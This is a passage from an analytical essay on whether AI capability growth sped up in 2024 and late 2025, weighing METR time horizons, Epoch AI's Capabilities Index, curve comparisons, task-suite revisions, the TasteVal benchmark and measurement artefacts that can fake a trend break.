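Even then the forecaster has only about a 50% chance of confirming the change, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. A 90% chance takes about 12 months. The wait is longer if the old slope is estimated from a short record. For a 50% chance, it rises from 9 months to nearly 11 if the slope comes from one year of models, and to 28 if it comes from nine months of models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a case of this. The analysis found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, but the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left little power to detect a break.

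A forecaster who rules out a level shift can get an answer sooner. If the new line has to join the old one at a known date, the variance falls to $3\sigma^2/(nT^2)$ and the wait falls to under 6 months. But if the level did jump, the forecaster would mistake the jump for an acceleration.

The next table shows how the 9 months changes with the scatter and the number of frontier models released each year.

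| Scatter, in doublings | 5 models a year | 10 models a year | 20 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 11 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

Halving the scatter shortens the time needed to confirm an acceleration by 37%, while doubling the number of models shortens it by 21%. Smaller accelerations take much longer to confirm. With the original scatter and release rate, a change in doubling time from 7 months to 5 takes 16 months to confirm.

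The formula implies that eight times the noise makes the wait $8^{2/3} = 4$ times as long, close to the 4.1 that the researchers found in their simulations. It also helps explain how they could detect an acceleration so quickly. Their example settings have 60 models a year and a scatter of 0.05 units, or about 0.27 doublings of time horizon by the paper's conversion. If all 60 models counted, the formula would give a wait of about three months. There are far fewer real frontier models, and METR's measurements of them are noisier.

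The formula predicts that confirming a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long as confirming a twofold one, but the researchers found little difference in their simulations. Perhaps many of the early detections were chance crossings of the threshold, which would happen about as soon whatever the true acceleration was.

### Noisier scores, related models and records

The scatter has grown as models have approached the limits of METR's task suite. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If the estimate for every new model were this uncertain, the wait would be 13 months. A few tasks can also change a score substantially. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, and it fell from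 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. At the old rate of growth, going from just over 7 hours to 12 takes about five months.

The formula also assumes that models deviate from the trend independently of each other, which is unlikely for successive models from one developer. Suppose the ten models a year come in pairs whose members always deviate by the same amount. The forecaster then has only five independent observations a year and has to wait 11 months. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) made the same point about environmental data in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, where they showed that the years needed to detect a trend increase with the size and persistence of the noise. Errors from the test itself are less harmful. If a task suite overstates every model's horizon by the same factor, the slope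 is unaffected, and METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual scores.

Many analysts keep only record-setting models, which leaves them with few observations. Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models released over four years had 17 records, about four a year. At that rate the wait is about 12 months. Even with all four years of data, Epoch's 90% interval for the size of the 2024 speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

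Record scores also tend to be lucky ones, especially when developers release more models. If two equally capable models come out in a quarter and each score has an error of half a doubling, the better score will be 0.28 doublings too high on average. With eight such models, the best will be 0.71 too high. The increase of 0.43 doublings equals three months of progress at the old rate, though no model has improved. When an analyst carries the best score forward from day to day, more frequent releases also leave less time for the record to fall behind the underlying trend. To avoid this, Epoch AI also drew straight lines between successive records and used the daily values along them, and its main conclusions did not change.

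*TasteVal* (2026), which compares how efficiently AI systems and human experts use computing power when they choose research experiments, also found a break in a short record. It computed a Chow F-statistic at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and placed the break in December 2025. If three models come out 1.2 months apart with a scatter of half a doubling, the slope of a line through them has a standard error of 3.5 doublings a year, twice the gap between the two growth rates in the example above. By October 2026 the period after the break had lasted about ten months, close to the 9 months calculated for time horizon, though the scatter in this measure may differ. The paper also reports that the points lay above a single trend line at both ends and below it in the middle, which would also happen if the trend were a smooth upward curve.

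The available data often cannot settle whether growth follows a line or a curve. Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 AI systems when they reanalysed METR's chart, which ended in May 2026. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a separate analysis, fitted four shapes of growth to an earlier version of the data: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. But the straight line implied that models would reach a time horizon of 125 years in July 2032, on average, and the quadratic curve put the date at December 2029. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the date implied by the author's initial assumptions.

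## The 2024 acceleration in measures of AI capability

The first evidence of a speed-up came from time horizons. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that horizons had doubled about every 7 months for models released since 2019, and suggested that the doubling time had shortened to about 4 months in 2024. Only about six models supported the shorter figure, and METR presented it as tentative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that steady doubling fitted the whole record much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

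Later that year the researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ran their detection method on real benchmark results. It placed a breakpoint in April 2024, with the frontier rising by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration. They had also estimated that each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by $e^{3.69}$, which turns the two slopes into doubling times:

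$$\frac{12 \ln 2}{3.69 \times 0.352} \approx 6.4 \text{ months}, \qquad \frac{12 \ln 2}{3.69 \times 0.689} \approx 3.3 \text{ months}.$$

These are close to METR's 7 and 4. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both series cover many of the same models and the researchers fitted the conversion to METR's horizons.

Epoch AI then looked for a break in its Capabilities Index, using data from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and got the best fit at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 per year after it. The BIC comparison gave a factor of 5.7 in favour of two lines over one, which would raise a 20% prior probability of a break to about 59%. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records with replacement, two lines had the better BIC about 80% of the time.

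The growth rate before the breakpoint rests on weaker evidence than the rate after it. Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint. Three of those date from the winter of 2021–22, when few of today's benchmarks existed, and have 90% intervals 27 to 33 points wide. However, Epoch AI found that leaving out models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions. The same analysis of METR's time horizons gave a break in October 2024 and a smaller speed-up of 40%.

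### Eight curves compared

A test of one line against two can show that a single line fits badly, but a smooth upward curve might fit better than either. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well eight curves fit four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the coding benchmark mentioned earlier. The mathematics index combined results on individual questions from several benchmarks, ranging from school competition problems to the research-level problems of FrontierMath.

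| Curve | Form | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope between the two groups |
| Optional breakpoint | One line, or two if BIC prefers them | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
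| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises at a pace that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

For time horizon, these curves describe its logarithm, so even the single line means steady doubling, and the exponential means a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions, not by their fit to past data, using a method called expanding-window cross-validation. It works like this:

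1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early date, such as June 2024 for ECI.
2. Predict the later observations and record the errors.
3. Add one observation to the data, refit every curve and predict again.
4. Carry on to the end of the record, then average each curve's errors.

Epoch AI measured error using the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It computed RMSE for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose 6 months as the main test before seeing the results, so it could not pick the horizon with the most striking answer.

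The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow one round of this comparison. Suppose the data stop with GPT-5 in August 2025. A line through the six records that reasoning models had set by then rises by 14 points a year. Four more records followed within six months, and the line's errors on them are 2.3, 1.2, 0.1 and 1.1 points, an RMSE of 1.4. A single line through all eleven records since GPT-4 rises by 12 points a year and has an RMSE of 1.8 on the same four records. The reasoning line's RMSE is 0.4 points lower, but the 90% intervals on the four scores extend roughly 2 points or more either way. A forecaster needs many such rounds before the ranking means much. Extended to June 2026, the reasoning line reaches 162.1 and the single line 158.5, compared with an actual record of 162.5 that month.

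Epoch AI also used four versions of the data. One kept only models that beat every earlier one, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. To test how robust each winning curve was, the researchers deleted one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these deletions joined it in a set of best performers.

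ECI, time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single linear trend from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across the three measures. Its second line started higher than the first and rose two to three times as fast, so the estimated change was both a level shift and an acceleration. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

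A single line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and may not use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. If so, the speed-up did not reach every kind of coding. But the record before reasoning models is too short to rule out a speed-up on this benchmark.

The three positive results out of four are not fully independent, because the same companies' models appear in every series and ECI itself includes mathematics and coding benchmarks. Cross-validation hides future scores from each curve, but it does not correct for hindsight in the list of curves, which the researchers chose in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in August 2024 had no second group of models to fit a line to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that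 a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

### Spring or autumn

The two estimates that date the break to April 2024 are evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused it, because the first reasoning model was released on 12 September 2024. Even the 90% interval for the ECI breakpoint, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends about three weeks before that release.

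Part of the discrepancy comes from requiring the lines to meet. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fit, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 on the day the first ones appeared, and the line for other models is at 132.6. Two lines that must join can only approximate this 4.7-point gap by bending early and climbing to the higher level. The two fitted lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, so a joined fit to a jump in September would tend to put the bend between those months, which makes April plausible.

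But progress may also have sped up among models that do not write out long reasoning. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus, the next model to beat it, scored only 126.5. Over the following twelve months, the best score among non-reasoning models rose 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The fitted slope of 6 points a year averages a year of almost no gain with a year of rapid growth.

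Some of the growth in 2024 may reflect the end of a pause rather than a lasting acceleration. In the longer data series that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 scored 7 points above the previous best model. Scores then stood still, and it looks as if GPT-4 had brought gains forward and rivals needed a year to catch up. A series that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts at a high point, which flattens the early slope and exaggerates any later acceleration. There are too few models to rule out either explanation. It seems safest to say that the change came between the spring and the end of 2024, and to leave the cause to evidence about training methods.

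### Curves that agree until they are extended

Although the reasoning split performed best, Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted each individual measure well, and concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The curves are hard to tell apart because any smooth curve looks like a line with a constant bend over a short enough stretch. A few years of noisy scores can show that there is a bend, but telling a quadratic from an exponential requires measuring how the bend changes, which is a much smaller effect.

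Three ECI records set about 18 months apart illustrate this: GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023, o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026. The table shows how four curves behave when drawn exactly through all three points.

| Curve | June 2025 | September 2026 | September 2027 | March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines, joined at September 2024 | 148 | 166 | 181 | 203 |
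| Quadratic | 146 | 169 | 192 | 237 |
| Exponential | 146 | 170 | 205 | 304 |
| Hyperbola | 145 | 173 | 236 | infinite since late 2028 |

In June 2025, between the second and third records, the curves are within 3 points of each other, which is about the uncertainty of one score. Six months after the last record they are 7 points apart, and after 18 months they are 55 points apart, more than the total rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 Pro.

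New data do not quickly show which curve is right either. At the start of September 2026 the record was still 162.5, below all four curves, which would have encouraged a forecaster to pick the slowest. In November, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was almost on the exponential curve, though it comes from a different version of the index.

S-curves, which eventually flatten, are also hard to extrapolate. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR had seen no sign of slowing in time horizons, so it did not adopt an S-curve for them.

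The choice of curve adds only modest error to forecasts of about six months, and the reasoning split has the best record at that range. In a three-year forecast, the choice of curve determines nearly the whole result, and the evidence about 2024 gives little help in making it. Cross-validation at a 6-month horizon measures accuracy only six months out, so even the most extreme curve in the table could do well on it and still be useless for 2029.

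### The record since 2024

In January 2026, METR wrote that its updated task suite had relatively few tasks that the latest generation of models could not do, and from May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On the updated suite, time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months. Changing the task suite can itself alter a trend, but the new doubling time is at least no longer than the tentative estimate of 4 months from March 2025. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

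ErnestScribbler's check of the human completion times did not test for one possible bias in the growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. More skilled people finish sooner, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. Later models' horizons would then be too low, which would hide some of the growth. This bias therefore would not explain away a speed-up.

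The uneven scale of time horizon is a more serious worry, because Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. In Epoch AI's table of METR horizons, the frontier rose from 9 minutes at the start of 2024 to 39 minutes at the end, mostly inside that stretch. Some of the speed-up that METR first noticed may therefore have come from the scale.

But the timing does not fit that explanation well. GPT-4 was already in the flat stretch in March 2023, with a horizon of 5 minutes, yet the frontier then took about fifteen months to reach 19 minutes. An effect of the scale should have worn off when horizons passed 30 minutes in late 2024, and growth should have slowed. Instead, the horizon rose from 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 137 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling every 4.2 months.

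The ECI record rules out the milder explanations of the 2024 surge. If the surge had been a shock that faded, the best score would have returned to the old trend line, which Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models. That line reaches about 144 in June 2026, but the actual record was nearly 19 points higher. If the surge had only pulled later gains forward, a long plateau should have followed, but reasoning models set twelve more records between o1-mini and June 2026.

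A pure level shift is harder to rule out. Suppose reasoning models produced a single jump, complete when o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and growth then resumed at the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year. The record would have reached 149.4 in October 2025, within a point of the 150.3 that GPT-5 Pro scored that month. But over the next eight months the record rose by 12.2 points, a rate of 18 a year, and by June 2026 it was more than 7 points above the level-shift forecast.

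The straight line of 14 points a year averages out a jump in late 2024, fairly ordinary growth for most of 2025, and faster growth after that. A joined fit, such as the one with data to December 2025, has to count the jump as extra slope, which makes the acceleration look more settled than it was. The level-shift forecast also depends on where the jump ends. With o1-mini as the end point instead of o1, the forecast for October 2025 falls to 145.5, almost 5 points too low.

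METR, too, dates a further speed-up to late 2025. According to its November 2026 report on Anthropic, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have since advanced roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that was a separate break, the growth of 2026 should not be used as proof of what happened in 2024. The case for a lasting change of slope in 2024 then rests mainly on time horizons, which kept doubling about every four months while ECI was climbing slowly.

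Even that estimate is sensitive to single models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025, had a horizon of 162 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 5.4 months since o1. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later with a horizon of 289 minutes, which reduced the doubling time since o1 to 3.9 months. Both doubling times are shorter than 7 months, but the first would suggest a modest acceleration and the second a large one.

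More than two years of later data therefore show that the gains of 2024 lasted, and make a return to the old growth rate very unlikely. It is still unclear how much faster the new rate was before the next speed-up began. Estimates range from 40% faster, which Epoch AI found in time horizons, to two to three times as fast, which it found in a later comparison of curves.

### Tasks that a computer can grade

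The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that AI companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, and that a computer can check the answers. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. METR's original tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are also graded automatically and have clear instructions. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

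METR's November update also added more open-ended work. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of them clearly useful, and in another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America. These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but low scores from a single date can't show whether judgement improved more slowly after 2024. When METR compared other domains with its software tasks, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels.

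Some evidence suggests that AI capability is growing more slowly in practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own models do. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

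Four months of data from 2026 cannot show whether AI progress on practical work sped up in 2024, since there is no earlier growth rate to compare them with. Progress could have accelerated from a low level, or continued at its old pace while coding and mathematics improved faster. To find out, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to models from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

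## Breaks produced by the way capability is measured

A new set of test tasks can change the measured growth rate of AI capabilities even when the models stay the same, much as a new survey question can change the share of firms that report using AI. In January 2026, METR replaced TH1, the task suite it used for its first time horizon estimates, with TH1.1. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

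METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The second change raises the implied annual growth from the tenfold mentioned earlier to about 17-fold. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though that figure uses TH1 estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not retest. Growth since 2024 already looked 1.8 times as fast as this long-run rate on TH1, and switching to TH1.1 raised the ratio to 2.2.

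Much of the change came from revised scores for old models. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes under TH1 to 3.5 under TH1.1, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, and GPT-4's lower score accounts for four-fifths of that increase. The horizon of GPT-5, which lies between them, rose by 55%.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only weakly reassuring, because the interval describes how much the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite.

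The shape of the record changed too. The table gives average doubling times between four models, calculated from METR's estimates on each suite.

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 550 days | 830 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 110 days | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |

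On TH1, growth sped up in 2024 and then held roughly steady. On TH1.1, it sped up more sharply and then slowed, which looks more like a jump in level followed by moderately fast growth. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, whose horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and software, about 6 minutes when METR changed either one, and about 5 when it changed both. The 95% interval for the last estimate is 3 to 10 minutes, which is too wide to show which shape is right.

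### Errors that grow with capability

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, which helps explain why doubling times changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in those averages, which widened the intervals around horizons by 14%, and accounted for failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. Even if the smallest increase applied to the oldest model and the largest to the newest, the correction for failed attempts would add only 0.2 doublings to the growth over the whole record.

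The reanalysis is compatible with the larger change between TH1 and TH1.1 because ErnestScribbler varied the human times for existing tasks, while METR changed the tasks.

Errors that affect strong models more than weak ones are more dangerous because they change the slope of the trend line. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one that METR had just corrected. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its code had included a penalty that made these curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about 0.3 doublings, and changed those of earlier models less.

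Noise in the task lengths may have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable human time, 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so the models that solve those tasks get horizons that are too long. METR's rough correction would reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

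A 30% reduction is about half a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, six months contain about two doublings, so a bias of this size that affected only the newest models could account for about a quarter of the growth over six months, but only about 6% over two years. Such artefacts are therefore a bigger problem when judging the latest jump than when judging the speed-up of 2024.

Better results can shorten a model's measured time horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

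Changing the success threshold is not an independent check either, because METR fits each model's curve with only two adjustable numbers, so the top and bottom of the curve cannot move separately. METR notes that better performance on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with a human baseline instead of using a fixed success rate. Its horizon is the task length where the two success curves cross, below which the model is more reliable than the human baseline. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Much of the difference could come from geometry, because when two lines have similar slopes, a small upward shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. If success falls with task length about 72% as steeply for people as for models, the crossing point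 moves 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which is enough to produce the whole gap.

### The stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found the nearly flat stretch of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes by fitting two models to METR's results. In the simpler one, the probability $p$ that an AI solves a task of length $t$ follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

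where $\alpha$ is the AI's ability, $\beta$ is a constant shared by all AIs, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR uses a straight line for $f$. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve that can bend but in this case never falls. They fitted it on four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicted results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every group. On average, the spline did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

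An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which $\beta f(\log_2 t)$ equals $\alpha$, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot where $f$ is nearly flat. Suppose ability rises steadily and horizons double every 6 months wherever $f$ has its usual slope. Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes 3.9 doublings, or 23 months. If $f$ is only a quarter as steep in that range, the same increase takes 6 months. The horizon's growth appears to speed up at 2 minutes and slow down at 30, though ability grows steadily throughout.

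On TH1.1, most of the crossing happened between GPT-4o (May 2024), which had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), which had one of 60 minutes. Growth was also fastest between those two releases, which looks suspicious.

The same study largely rules out this problem in METR's published trend. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates from their fuller model, which also allows for differences between groups of tasks, to match METR's horizons. The two sets of numbers were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR's straight line has to fit tasks of every length, so the flat stretch hardly affects it, and the published horizons behave more like measurements of ability than like true time horizons. The bend in METR's published curve therefore also appears in estimated ability. A horizon calculated with the spline is a more literal measure of how long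 a task an AI can do, but it is more prone to false bends.

Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in their fit and do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. They warn that for longer tasks, difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with human time. This matters for the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. If difficulty levels off somewhere above 30 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability, and checks on a straight-line fit would not show why.

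### One experiment, two growth rates

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn calculated two measures from the same runs of *TasteVal*, and the December 2025 break appears in only one of them.

The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI under test proposes experiments, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run has 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per problem, and recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each problem is the expert baseline.

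The first measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach the lower of their two final scores, divided by the time the model needed to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The second measure, the performance multiplier, uses only the final result, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

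| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Chow F-statistic | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value from simulated records | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months | no significant break |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months | no significant break |
| Doubling time with a single trend | poor fit | 14.6 months |

For both measures, the F-statistic is largest at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. With only 17 frontier models in the fit, the test could easily miss a modest break, so a p-value of 0.12 does not show that final scores grew at a constant rate. But any acceleration in final scores was much weaker than the one in computing time.

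Early experiments in a research run often bring larger gains than later ones, which could explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert scores 0.4 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10 and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 0.4 after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.125, because the expert reached that score in 5 hours. A model that finishes at 0.8 gets 0.25, and one that finishes at 1.0 gets 1.0. Raising the final score from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore doubles the multiplier, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 quadruples the multiplier. Steady growth in final scores would then look like accelerating growth in the multiplier as models approached the expert's level.

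The published scores fit this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the compute multiplier rose fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.12, while the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, but the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14. The saving in computing time is real and matters to a laboratory with more experiments to run than its chips can handle, but it isn't evidence that the quality of the final results is improving faster.

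### How firm the TasteVal break is

The break is more certain than its date. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of their data, choosing the breakpoint again each time. It fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of them, at GPT-5.4 in 20%, and at nearby releases in most of the rest. With this uncertainty included, the 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date at December 2025 would narrow it to 2.3 to 4.8 months. The doubling time before the break is much less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months.

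Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the method. Comparing every model with a single expert baseline can't separate very weak models from each other, and it doesn't measure how far a strong model exceeds the expert. The main analysis therefore compares each model with whichever of three references is closest in time (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and converts the results to a common scale. They tried comparing every model directly with the experts, changing the conversion rules, and fitting two lines that had to meet. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation. The break was significant in at least 91% of resampled data sets in every variation except one, where leaving out the two newest models reduced the share to 82%.

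When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, models had to invent their own measure of progress, and their scores fell. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model's lead was about eightfold with the scoring method visible and about ninefold with it hidden, so showing the scoring method did not obviously exaggerate the progress between the two models. Four problems are too few to rule out a moderate difference between those leads.

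Adding the break to the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up AI research, changes its forecasts considerably. Under parameters chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, skill at choosing experiments doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since the break. When that figure is used instead, better research choices alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The median arrival of superintelligence also moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

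Before the break, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points, slower than the simulation assumes. The same benchmark could therefore move the forecast in either direction, depending on whether the forecaster believes the break will last. Jaffe and Sherburn call their substitution a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent rate will continue and that skills they did not measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, will improve just as fast.

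### Capability has no natural unit

Some critics argue that no measure of capability can establish an acceleration, because capability has no natural unit. A five-point gain on a capability index may not represent the same improvement at the low end as at the high end, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 30.

The distances between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on an S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI assumes has the same form on every benchmark. This curve determines whether going from 30% to 50% on a benchmark is a bigger improvement than going from 80% to 95%. If the form could differ between benchmarks, the scores would show which models are better but not by how much. An analyst could then make a bend in the trend appear or disappear by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others.

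Agreement between two indices may not confirm a break, because both could share the same distortion. The 2024 speed-up appears in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons. Around that time, benchmark developers introduced many harder tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. METR's suite has a similar divide, since 66 of its tasks are very short single actions and most of the others are longer pieces of work.

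Tests with many steps can exaggerate an improvement. If a model completes each step correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. These indices measure ability in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, the improvement is 0.75 units on single steps and 1.02 on ten-step tasks. As models move from short tests to long ones, steady progress per step can therefore look like an acceleration. Epoch AI fits a separate steepness for each benchmark, which should remove some of this effect, but limited data link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

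A critic of METR's graph argues on the news site Transformer that many of the benchmarks showing similar trends in other kinds of work rely on guessed human times, use unrealistic tasks and cover skills for which AI companies train aggressively. If so, agreement between those benchmarks would be weak evidence that METR's trend is sound.

This argument weakens the evidence from agreement between indices, but it doesn't mean that every break is an artefact. A scale that is stretched at one level of ability exaggerates growth only while models pass through that level. The further speed-up in late 2025 came when horizons were far longer than in 2024, so the critics would need a second distortion to explain it. The choice of success curve also seems to matter less than the critics might expect. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many different curves still give exponential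 growth in horizons.

Many practical questions also don't depend on equal units. A company deciding when to hand over day-long programming jobs needs to know when a model will complete them reliably, and it can count the successes. Computing hours and money have units of their own, so if a model needs half the computing time of an expert, the saving can be measured. The argument does rule out a confident claim that AI in general is now improving "twice as fast", because a forecaster can only say that about a particular measure.

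### Separating an artefact from a change in the models

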